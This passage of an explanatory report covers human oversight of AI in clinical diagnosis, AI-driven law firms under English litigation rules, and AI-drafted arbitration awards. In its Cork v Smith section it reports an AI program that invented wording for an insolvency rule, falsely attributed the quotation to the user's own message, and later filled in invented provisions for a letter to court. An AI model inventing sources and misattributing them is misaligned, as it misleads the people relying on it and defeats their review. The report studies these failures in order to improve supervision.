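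Eight weeks later, physicians looked up the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. The AI had listed the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Raters who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety between the AI's plans and the clinic's, but rated the clinic's as more practical and cost-effective. The clinic's doctors had advantages over the AI, including access to the medical record, a physical examination and the AI's transcript.

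The study also shows how easily review can lapse. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians returned about their appointments, they reported having no chance to read the AI's transcript or summary. This did little harm in Boston, where the clinician was about to see the patient anyway. If the clinicians' only role had been to approve the AI's plan, those cases would have had no meaningful review. Halfway through the study, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one because the chat had become slow, so supervisors watched two versions of the system, each with fifty patients.

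The study had no comparison group, and having a physician watch every chat saves no time. Brodeur and colleagues present the live supervision as a safeguard for early research. Larger trials would have to establish which cases need less supervision.

### Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested for automation bias in physicians using ChatGPT-4o. Qazi, Ali and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) describes the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half the physicians got the original suggestions. For the other half, the researchers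 inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Physicians given the original advice scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if performance on the other cases didn't change, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

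That is a large effect, but automation bias may not explain all of it. Every physician in the trial had AI advice, so the study didn't measure how they would have done alone. Physicians lost marks if they copied a wrong suggestion, which is over-reliance, but also if they rejected it and couldn't solve the case themselves, which is not.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29, an expert who had been wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

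*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial that found much less harm. The AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists did worse with the AI than without it in 32 observations, and 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's mistake. Those 12 cases are only 0.2% of all observations but one for every ten wrong predictions, so the overall harm was small mainly because the AI was rarely wrong.

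Accurate AI advice helps doctors in some trials, but the title of one web-based study states both the benefit and the risk: *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). An early trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found no significant improvement when physicians had access to GPT-4, even though GPT-4 did well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI outperformed doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

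If having a doctor supervise the AI doesn't raise the score, the doctor is probably correcting some answers and making others worse. The lack of improvement may be partly due to the use of written cases, which give the AI all the information it needs. A real patient may leave out an important symptom, and a doctor in the room has a better chance of finding it.

### What the colonoscopy study can show about lost skill

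A reviewer also has to remain able to do the work without the AI. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on certain days. It compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors performed both sets. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6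 to 10.5).

The doctors may have lost some of their skill, but other things also changed between the two periods. Patients in the second period were more often male and slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they could only adjust for what the centres had recorded.

A more serious problem is that Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to examine people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who went through the same suspension without getting the software, which would have helped to separate these explanations from the effect of AI.

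In the study's second period, detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. The difference could be chance. But if the patients or the workload had changed, we would expect detection to fall both with and without the AI. Lost skill could also explain the pattern if the software made up for only part of the loss.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. She also notes that detection at these centres was low compared with the US target of 35%. Even a real fall over three months might reflect poorer attention on days without AI, and attention could recover much faster than a lost skill.

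Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and in a reply to critics they called the work hypothesis-generating. To settle the question, a trial would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test all of them without it.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among those critics, and their letter had the same title as the study. They distinguish automation bias, a lapse during patient care, from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the machine does well and focus on other work. They consider reallocation unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills that people need if the AI is absent or misleading. But a doctor whose main job is to check the AI uses those skills all day.

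### How many errors get past the reviewer

A simple formula shows how much protection prior review gives. Let $e$ be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, $s$ the share that a person reviews and $c$ the share of errors in the reviewed cases that she catches and corrects. If the reviewed cases are a random sample, review removes a fraction $sc$ of the errors, and the error rate that remains is

$$e(1 - sc)$$

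The table uses made-up values to illustrate this. The AI is wrong in 5% of cases.

| Cases reviewed in advance | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| 10% | 60% | 47 |
| All | 60% | 20 |
| All | 20% | 40 |

Reviewing a tenth of the cases removes few of the errors. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 45, because she would never see the other 900 cases. Full review by someone who catches few errors also gives poor protection, although it looks thorough and costs as much as careful review.

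Improving the AI can make up for less review. An AI with an error rate of about 2.1% leaves as many errors when 10% of its outputs are reviewed as the AI with a 5% error rate does under full review. This is the best argument for relaxing supervision as a system proves reliable, but it depends on a reliable estimate of the error rate $e$.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one, which the guardrailed AMIE study gives us reason to doubt. If they spoil a share $h$ of the correct answers they see, the formula needs an extra term, $s(1-e)h$. With full review and the values above, spoiling 2% of correct answers adds 19 errors per 1,000 cases, which nearly doubles the number left. At a little over 3%, review adds as many errors as it removes. This threshold falls as the AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct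 answers to spoil.

Retrospective review, as in Utah's later phases, provides none of this protection. The initial error rate is then $e$, however good the reviewer is. If she finds on Friday that the AI approved the wrong drug on Monday, the patient may have been taking it since Tuesday. The finding can still limit the damage if someone reaches the patient in time, and it can prevent similar errors if someone changes or stops the system.

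That information is also biased. Suppose the reviewer checks 100 of the 1,000 cases afterwards. About five will be wrong, and if she catches 60% of errors, she'll report three, so the organisation will think its error rate is 3% instead of 5%. To correct the estimate, it has to know $c$, which it can't work out from her review alone. It could plant known mistakes among the cases, as the researchers in Pakistan did, or have a second reviewer check the cases that the first one passed.

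### Designs meant to improve review

The evidence for explanations as a remedy is discouraging, though a reviewer who can see the AI's reasons might spot a bad one. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. Brodeur and colleagues examined AMIE's internal reasoning in the Boston study and concluded that showing it to physicians was unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

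Training might help, but the physicians in Pakistan were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of it. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course. The reviewers in the guardrailed AMIE study had no special training in oversight. Vedadi and colleagues expect that such training would improve the results, but they haven't tested this.

Another proposal is to require doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Everett's trial tested both orders, and doctors did better than with conventional resources whether they saw the AI's answer first or second. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also answered first, yet some still abandoned correct answers. An initial answer at least leaves a record, so a hospital can see when the AI changed a doctor's mind and whether the change was for the better.

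A newer idea is to tell reviewers when to doubt the AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI and six written cases. According to Decentrialz, a website that lists clinical trials, physicians in the test group learn how accurate the model usually is and see a colour that shows its confidence in each case. The colour can only help if the model is less confident when it is wrong. In the Boston study, AMIE's confidence rose during the conversation but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right.

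The same weakness limits escalation, which could otherwise be very valuable. In the illustrative example, if the 10% of cases under review contained half the errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in those cases would leave 35 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with 47 if the cases were chosen at random. If the AI can't tell which cases are doubtful, escalation is no better than random selection.

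Reviewers would also benefit from information beyond the AI's own account. In interviews, the physicians who oversaw guardrailed AMIE complained that they couldn't easily contact patients or escalate their care. Phoning the patient would use up some of the time the system saves, but it would give the reviewer evidence that the AI hadn't already filtered. No trial has yet measured how many errors such calls would catch.

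Van de Sande and colleagues recommend protecting skills with regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and with separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits are sensible because a decline in unaided work could go unnoticed in a combined figure. The case for switching the AI off is less certain. The Polish doctors were doing nearly half of their examinations without AI in the months when their detection rate fell. If the fall was a real loss of skill, that much practice didn't prevent it.

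## AI-driven law firms and the rules for delegating litigation

In England and Wales, it is a crime to run a court case for someone else without authorisation. Solicitors are authorised, and since Victorian times they have passed much of the work to unauthorised clerks. In 2025 and 2026 the courts had to decide how far the law allows this, as the first law firms were passing the same work to software.

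### Garfield and small debts

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it was the first firm to offer its services solely through an AI litigation assistant. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, developed the assistant with the physicist Daniel Long.

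A plumber with an unpaid £900 invoice can upload it, along with any contract. Garfield checks whether he is still in time to sue and uses the public register of companies to see whether the debtor is solvent. It offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50, and prompts him to review the facts in the letter first. If the debtor replies, Garfield drafts a response. It can then issue a claim, apply for judgment if the debtor doesn't defend it, and prepare the documents for a trial.

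The client must approve each step, and Garfield can't propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. Young describes the system as a hybrid of a language model and an expert system (a program built from specialists' knowledge) that follows the courts' procedural rules.

The client's approval is a better check on the facts than on the law. The plumber knows whether he fixed the boiler and what he charged, but he probably can't tell whether Garfield has worked out the time limit correctly, so the firm has to check that. The SRA's warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) explains that AI has no separate legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable for any work they do with it.

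At launch, Young monitored every document the system generated in live claims. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Utah's plan for Doctronic was similar, except that it fixed the number of patients in each phase in advance.

The London law firm Slaughter and May reports Garfield's own figures of more than 600 claims started and over £500,000 recovered or resolved in just over a year. Garfield had four solicitors when it launched. If that number hasn't changed, each would have had about three new claims a week, few enough for a solicitor to read everything. If the firm grows, its solicitors will be under pressure to check only a sample.

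### The £7,000 claim

In 2026, Garfield helped Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, win £7,000 in unpaid fees from a client at Wandsworth County Court. Young claims that this was the first court victory anywhere for an AI-powered law firm.

The AI wrote the letter before the claim, prepared and issued the claim, and responded to the client's defence and counterclaim. It also helped with the directions questionnaire, a form that courts use to plan a case, drafted four witness statements and prepared the trial bundle, the file of documents for the hearing. Shortly before trial, Garfield instructed a junior barrister, Dominic Li, to argue the case. Li said the case depended on whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were, and he called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise".

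This result is more impressive than winning an undefended claim for an unpaid invoice, because the client fought the claim and there was a real dispute about the facts. But one win is little evidence of how often the system makes mistakes. The judgment is unreported, so what is known about how the work was divided comes from Garfield and the barrister. Young says the judge must have known of Garfield's role from the court papers, though the judge didn't comment on it.

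When a case depends on what two people said to each other, the court needs each witness's own recollection. A fluent draft of a witness statement could easily contain an added detail that the witness then adopts, and Taquidir would have had to catch any such addition herself.

### The Mazur case

The leading case on delegating litigation began as a dispute over legal fees. A law firm, Charles Russell Speechlys, claimed more than £50,000 from two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and hired a second firm to recover the money. An employee of the second firm drafted the claim and submitted it through the court's website. He was not authorised to conduct litigation, but a solicitor supervised him, spoke to him regularly about individual cases and met him monthly to discuss his work. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, argued that he had broken the law.

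The Legal Services Act 2007 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to "carry on" certain reserved activities without being entitled to. One of these activities is the "conduct of litigation".

In September 2025, Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in the High Court that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation, but may not conduct it under the solicitor's supervision. The SRA and the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, had both argued for this distinction, although the SRA had told the firm in the case nine months earlier that it had no concerns. The ruling affected many organisations that had let unauthorised staff conduct litigation under supervision for years. Law centres, which give free legal advice and can have five unauthorised caseworkers for every solicitor, had to reorganise.

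The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. In the main judgment, Birss (2026) interpreted the two parts of the statutory phrase separately. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim or serving documents. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation means to direct and control those tasks and be responsible for them. A clerk who issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf therefore commits no offence, because the solicitor is carrying on the litigation.

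Birss relied partly on an 1888 case, which held that a solicitor's clerk who worked in the City of London was not carrying on business there, because the business was his employer's. Birss also reasoned that solicitors had delegated this work for more than a century before the Act, that Parliament must have known about it, and that nothing suggested Parliament wanted to stop it.

One objection to this reading is that the Act expressly exempts people who work under supervision for some other reserved activities, such as probate, but not for the conduct of litigation. Birss accepted that this could mean Parliament didn't want an exemption for litigation, but he thought it unsafe to draw that conclusion because each activity has its own history.

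### How much control the solicitor must keep

The parties disagreed about what a solicitor must do to stay in charge. The Law Society at first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents in every case before anyone starts proceedings, even if the deadline is about to pass and nobody can reach the solicitor. The SRA thought this too strict and said staff could start simple debt claims without prior approval if they followed detailed flow charts on what to do, what to consider and when to ask for help. The professional judgement would then remain with the solicitor who had designed the process. The Law Society later agreed.

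Birss required neither. On his reading, an unauthorised person may perform any task within the conduct of litigation if the solicitor keeps responsibility for it and exercises "proper direction, management supervision and control". The details are for regulators to decide. Some work will need prior approval, while regular meetings and sample checks may be enough for routine work.

The SRA had wanted the limit on delegation to depend on professional judgement, so that an employee could do the work with little discretion but not with a lot. Under Birss's approach, an employee may use discretion as long as a solicitor directs the work and is responsible for it. The amount of discretion still matters, but mainly for deciding how closely the solicitor should supervise.

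According to the Court of Appeal's public summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), a solicitor who delegates litigation keeps formal responsibility for each step, as well as wider professional duties that include acting independently, maintaining proper standards and serving the client's best interests. Lady Justice Andrews, who agreed with Birss, added that courts should look at whether the employee is really acting on the solicitor's behalf. An employee who isn't commits an offence.

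The court also couldn't give a complete list of the tasks that count as conducting litigation. The table shows how the points it did decide apply to the £7,000 claim.

| Work in the £7,000 claim | Who did it | Is it the conduct of litigation? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter before the claim | AI | Unlikely, because it comes before litigation |
| Preparing and issuing the claim | AI | Issuing it is |
| Response to the defence and counterclaim | AI | Serving it is, but the position on drafting is less clear |
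| Directions questionnaire | AI helped | Unsettled |
| Four witness statements | AI | High Court judges have disagreed |
| Trial bundle | AI | Unsettled |
| Arguing the case at trial | Barrister | No, but advocacy is a separate reserved activity |

At least one thing the AI did, issuing the claim, was therefore a task that only an authorised person may carry on.

### Does the ruling extend to software?

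*Mazur* was about employees, but its reasoning fits software well in one respect. The reasoning depends on whether a solicitor directs the work and is responsible for it, regardless of who or what carries it out. Software can't take on responsibility at all, so it can't take over the solicitor's, as a clerk might. The offence also applies only to "a person", so a program can't commit it.

The purposes that Birss identified in the Act also support the extension. He thought that delegation lowers costs and improves access to justice, and a £7.50 letter does both for a plumber who would otherwise write off the debt. In 2024 Birss praised AI like Garfield's as central to what could be done for access to justice, though a judge's remarks out of court aren't law.

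But his argument from history doesn't carry over to AI agents. Parliament in 2007 can be taken to have known about solicitors' clerks, but not about AI agents that issue claims. The Act also lets regulators make rules for a law firm's unauthorised employees, so a clerk who oversteps may face consequences himself. The SRA can discipline a solicitor who uses a program, but it can't use penalties to deter the program itself.

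Control is a more serious problem. A flow chart keeps judgement with the solicitor only if the person or machine using it follows it. The SRA defines AI as technology whose outputs nobody has explicitly determined or programmed in advance, which makes it close to the opposite of a flow chart. A solicitor who gives a general-purpose chatbot a login to the court's website and tells it to recover a debt has arguably directed very little of the work.

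The ruling probably covers software that a solicitor actually directs. The historical objection is weak because Birss also relied on the ordinary meaning of "carry on", which doesn't depend on who performs the task. The objection about control means that only some systems will qualify. Garfield is a fairly good candidate because it uses an expert system, handles a fixed type of claim and seeks client approval.

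The answer is different if no solicitor is involved. Birss discussed *Ndole*, a 2018 case in which an unauthorised company served a claim form for a business that had no solicitor. People may run their own cases, but they can't delegate that right, and the company had taken responsibility for serving the form. A postman who delivers the same envelope does nothing wrong, because his task is purely mechanical. A technology company whose agent issued and served claims for the public would look much more like the company in *Ndole* than the postman. It could still give legal advice without authorisation, because the Act doesn't reserve advice to lawyers.

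### Good and bad supervision

*Mazur* left the details to regulators, so the SRA rewrote its guidance on supervision. New Law Journal dates the new version to June 2026, and Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that it grew from nine pages to 24. The SRA's *Effective supervision* does not prescribe one model. Firms should consider how much harm a mistake could do, how much judgement the work needs, how experienced the staff are and how much time the supervisor has. They should also record their reasons.

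The SRA offers one of the guidance's fictional case studies as a model. In it, a firm handles low-value injury claims from road accidents. One solicitor supervises three legal executives, who manage five paralegals. The solicitor writes all the standard documents and processes, meets the legal executives every week, studies data on settlements and complaints, and runs audits. Staff may write to medical experts and summarise their reports, but the solicitor decides whether a report is good enough and whether it helps the claim.

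The other firms do worse:

- Six paralegals advise house buyers with a template for one developer's leases. The developer changes its terms, but nobody updates the template, and the partner in charge never checks the advice. The mistake goes unnoticed for more than five years, and a tribunal fines the firm £15,000.
- Twelve paralegals send out claims by following a process map, and some ignore information that doesn't fit it. Their supervisor works three days a week, has a background in criminal law and speaks to them about cases only when they ask. The fine is £30,000.
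- A firm gives high-risk work to junior staff and checks only a small sample because there is too much to read. The SRA says that it should pay for enough supervisors.
- A solicitor with a full caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months.

Software could easily repeat two of these failures. A program would apply an out-of-date lease template just as the paralegals did, and probably to more clients. An agent that always followed its process map would make the same mistake as the paralegals who ignored what defendants had told them. The model firm avoids this by leaving the solicitor to decide what the evidence means.

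The SRA also tells supervisors to include in their samples work that staff haven't asked them to check. This is sound advice for AI, since clinical studies have found that a system's confidence may not indicate when it is wrong. The SRA's requirement that supervision always include direct discussion between the supervisor and the person doing the work is harder to apply to AI. A solicitor can question an AI agent, but its answers about its own work may be as unreliable as the work.

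In its passage on AI, the SRA says that firms should make sure AI output receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and that an authorised individual must retain ultimate responsibility. The passage doesn't specify whether someone must read every document or only a sample. The SRA's general approach suggests that a sample could be enough for standard, low-risk work, which would allow Young's plan for Garfield.

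It would be much harder to justify for immigration cases. The SRA authorised LawFairy, an AI-driven firm that works in immigration, in February 2026, and the guidance names deportation among the harms that call for closer supervision. A mistake in a visa application could lose the client her right to stay, which is far more serious than the few pounds and embarrassment that result from a mistake in a debt letter.

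The SRA says it may take action where an unauthorised person is in practice making substantive decisions about a case, determining strategy, or dealing with the court as if responsible for the litigation. This is the closest it comes to separating bounded judgement from strategic autonomy. The passage is about people, but it is also a reasonable guide to what a solicitor shouldn't leave to an agent. For example, an agent that decides to accept £4,000 to settle a £7,000 claim is doing much more than preparing documents.

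### How supervision failed in *Cork v Smith*

*Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of failed supervision. The case involved Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, and a routine application. An insolvency practitioner, who manages the affairs of insolvent companies, was moving to a new firm, so the court had to transfer his cases to someone else. The draft order also released him from liability. Judge Mullen asked what power he had to grant that release for liquidations.

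A junior solicitor asked the question of an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced made-up wording for rule 12.37(5) that gave the court exactly this power. The real rule is about who may apply. The answer came with a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website, but the junior solicitor doesn't seem to have done so. The solicitor sent the wording to a senior associate without mentioning AI.

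The partner and the senior associate then approved the letter to the court. The partner, who had over 25 years' experience, replied that the documents looked "good to go" and accepted the quotation without checking it. The senior associate gave the letter only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it, and nobody had looked up the rule.

After these approvals, the junior solicitor asked the program where the quotation came from. It answered that it came from the solicitor's own earlier message, which was misleading because the program had invented the words and the solicitor had only repeated them. The program again recommended checking the text, or at least presenting it as a paraphrase. The solicitor removed the quotation marks but left the words in italics, set out as the text of the rule, and sent the letter nine minutes later.

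Mullen looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. When the junior solicitor pasted the real rule into the program, it produced a draft stating that the wording didn't exist and withdrawing the claim. But the senior associate assumed the wording was based on research, and told the junior solicitor to explain that it was a summary drawn from "X Y and Z". The solicitor copied this message into the program, which filled in the missing provisions, and the court received a second misleading letter defending the first.

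Mullen ordered witness statements and received 59 pages of the AI conversations. He made no final findings of fact and had no evidence from the junior solicitor. He accepted that the two senior lawyers hadn't meant to mislead him, but said they should have checked the quotation. The firm had already referred itself to the SRA, and he decided not to pursue contempt of court. He left the SRA to investigate whether the junior solicitor had honestly believed the letters.

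The senior lawyers share some of the blame with the junior solicitor, even though the program kept recommending a check, because review exists to catch this kind of mistake and the check would have taken a few minutes. They apparently assumed that a qualified solicitor quotes a statute only after reading it. That is a fair assumption about most solicitors working without AI, and the senior lawyers had no particular reason to drop it because they didn't know AI was involved. However, the firm had already warned staff in its policy about invented material and told them to check all AI output. Mullen thought that supervisors should make sure junior staff check AI references and say when they have used AI. Telling a reviewer takes almost no time and shows her where to look.

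Garfield's ban on proposing case law wouldn't have prevented this error, because the program invented a rule, not a case. Garfield's expert system might have, if the rules it relies on are accurate and up to date. Mullen also pointed out that nobody opposed the application, so no other lawyer could spot the mistake. The same is true of debt claims when the debtor never replies and the court enters judgment by default.

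### The August 2026 warning notice

By August, the SRA had seen enough cases to issue a formal warning. It received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, since people can only report an invented case if they notice it.

The SRA reminds solicitors that relying on AI is no defence if they put false citations before a court, and that supervisors may also be in breach if they failed to review the work adequately. Its other main concern is confidentiality. Entering a client's letters into a public AI tool may permanently destroy legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure. Checking the output later can't restore privilege, so firms also have to control what goes into the software. The SRA wants contractual and technical safeguards in place before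 anyone enters client information.

Most of this repeats duties that solicitors already had. The notice does not specify how much of an agent's output a firm must read when the agent handles thousands of similar claims.

### The United States

American lawyers have a similar duty. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model ethics rules that states can adopt. Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that help from non-lawyers is compatible with the lawyers' own professional obligations. In 2012, the ABA changed "assistants" to "assistance" in the rule's title, which made it clearer that the rule covers outside services as well as employees.

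In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA applied this rule and others to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Managers must set clear policies on the use of generative AI. The opinion is only advisory, because each state makes its own rules. It also mainly addresses lawyers who ask for a draft or research and then read the result. If an agent files a document by itself, the lawyer doesn't review it first, so the lawyer would presumably have to set stricter limits in advance to meet the same duty.

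England reserves a short list of legal activities for authorised people, but US states generally also forbid people without a licence to give legal advice about someone's particular situation. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence in California, because the program chose which legal exemptions to claim for the customer as well as typing his answers into forms. Texas is more permissive. Its statute excludes software from the definition of practising law if the product carries a clear statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice.

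A program that tells a plumber whether he has a claim, as Garfield does, could therefore be lawful in England without a solicitor but risky in California. Adding lawyers wouldn't solve every problem, because most states don't let non-lawyers own a share of a law firm, which makes it hard to raise money from outside investors the way Garfield did. Arizona is an exception. Elsewhere, it would be easier to sell the software to existing law firms, whose lawyers would have to supervise it. Garfield already offers this to English firms, which can use the system under their own name.

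## AI-drafted arbitration awards and court judgments

The two sides of a contract can agree to have an arbitrator, a private judge, decide their disputes instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called the award, then binds them much as a court judgment would. Garfield's software prepares one side's case, but since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of arbitration, has offered an AI that drafts the award.

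### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The AAA (2025) launched its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Suppose a roofer claims $30,000 from a builder, who refuses to pay because the roof leaks. The AAA will use the AI arbitrator only if both parties opt in and the case needs no hearing. The case then goes through five steps.

1. The roofer and the builder upload their arguments and evidence.
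2. The AI summarises each side's case.
3. Both sides check the summary and comment on it.
4. The AI assesses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with reasons.
5. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and signs it.

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. They trained it on more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction awards, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), although two lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400. Experts then labelled further examples to refine it. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) notes that the documents-only limit excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility. Written statements can still be false, and in documents-only cases nobody questions the people who wrote them.

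The third step is a good safeguard because the roofer will notice if the AI has overlooked his best argument. But the two sides comment only on the summary, so only the human arbitrator checks the reasoning in the draft award. She starts from a finished draft, and the clinical experiments give some reason to worry about reviewers in that position. She has one advantage over a physician who reviews an AI's notes, because everything the AI used is in the file, but it helps only if she reads the file.

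That reading takes time, which the tool is supposed to save. The AAA claims time savings of 20–25% and cost savings of 35–45%, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). It also projects that a case which normally takes 60–75 days will take 30–45. Comparing the midpoints of those ranges gives a time saving of 44%, well above the 20–25% claimed. All these figures are the AAA's own estimates from trials. As of March 2026, Quinn Emanuel reports, the AI arbitrator had not yet issued an award.

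The AAA received almost 12,000 business-to-business cases in 2025, according to its annual report, so it had no general shortage of disputes. Part of the explanation is that both sides must agree to use the faster procedure. If a roof leaks, for example, the builder may be in no hurry to get a decision and can keep the slower procedure by refusing.

In September 2025 the AAA planned to add other industries and higher-value claims in 2026. Its announcement in 2026 still listed only construction, with expansion expected later that year (AAA, 2026). The AAA has also introduced a Resolution Simulator, which makes a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one party's submission. This may help the roofer decide whether to settle, although the prediction doesn't take into account the builder's side of the dispute.

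### Why consent matters

A judge's power comes from the state, whereas an arbitrator's comes from the parties' agreement. If the parties agreed that a person would decide their dispute and a machine decided it instead, nobody gave the machine the power to make the award.

In the United States the Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an award on a few narrow grounds. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton lists them as exceeding the arbitrator's powers, misconduct and bias. Courts generally can't examine the reasoning, and Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough. A loser therefore has to attack the way the arbitrator reached the decision. He might argue that:

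- the arbitrator exceeded her powers by letting software decide;
- she relied on facts from outside the case file, which he had no chance to answer;
- she didn't tell the parties that she was using AI.

For the AAA's tool, the opt-in largely answers the first and third arguments, as long as the human arbitrator really does decide. Amy Schmitz, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that it is questionable whether courts would enforce an award that no person signs off on, even if both parties asked for a machine. Akin Gump notes that the New York Convention, the treaty under which most countries enforce each other's awards, covers awards "made by arbitrators" and lets a country refuse to enforce those that violate its public policy. A foreign court could therefore refuse to help the roofer collect, even if he won.

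It would be hard to prove that an arbitrator had delegated the reasoning. An award that repeats the AI's draft word for word might mean that the arbitrator never thought about it, or that she thought hard and agreed. A record of what she opened, queried and changed would help to distinguish the two, much as the AI conversations did in *Cork v Smith*. The Law360 article predicts that challenges will focus on whether the human exercised independent judgement, so institutions have a good reason to keep such records.

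### LaPaglia v Valve

John LaPaglia bought PC games on Steam, Valve's online shop. He claimed that Valve had raised prices through an illegal monopoly and sold him a defective game. An AAA arbitrator heard his claims together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025. The AI arbitrator was not involved because it didn't exist yet.

LaPaglia (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He objected that the arbitrator had joined the cases without his consent, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. No court has tested the four pieces of evidence he offered for his claim about AI.

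- The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but the arbitrator issued his 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and just before a trip to the Galapagos.
- He had told the parties that he once used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club.
- The award stated facts that nobody had put in evidence, for instance that the gaming platform Roblox has horror elements.
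- A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a machine had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that one probably had.

The last item is close to worthless, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text. The first two show only that the arbitrator was in a hurry and knew how to use ChatGPT. The stray facts are more serious and would be a problem even if he had found them himself, because LaPaglia couldn't contest facts he didn't know the arbitrator was considering.

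On 9 December 2025 the court dismissed the petition without considering any of this. Bloomberg Government explains that the court lacked jurisdiction because the petition raised no question of federal law and the amount in dispute was less than $75,000. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) adds that LaPaglia would have struggled to win anyway, because he would have had to prove that the use of AI amounted to a manifest disregard of the law or led the arbitrator to exceed his authority under the agreement.

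The AAA offers its AI arbitrator for low-value claims like the roofer's, many of which would also fall below the $75,000 threshold for federal court. State courts may therefore end up deciding how much an arbitrator can delegate.

### California's ban on delegation

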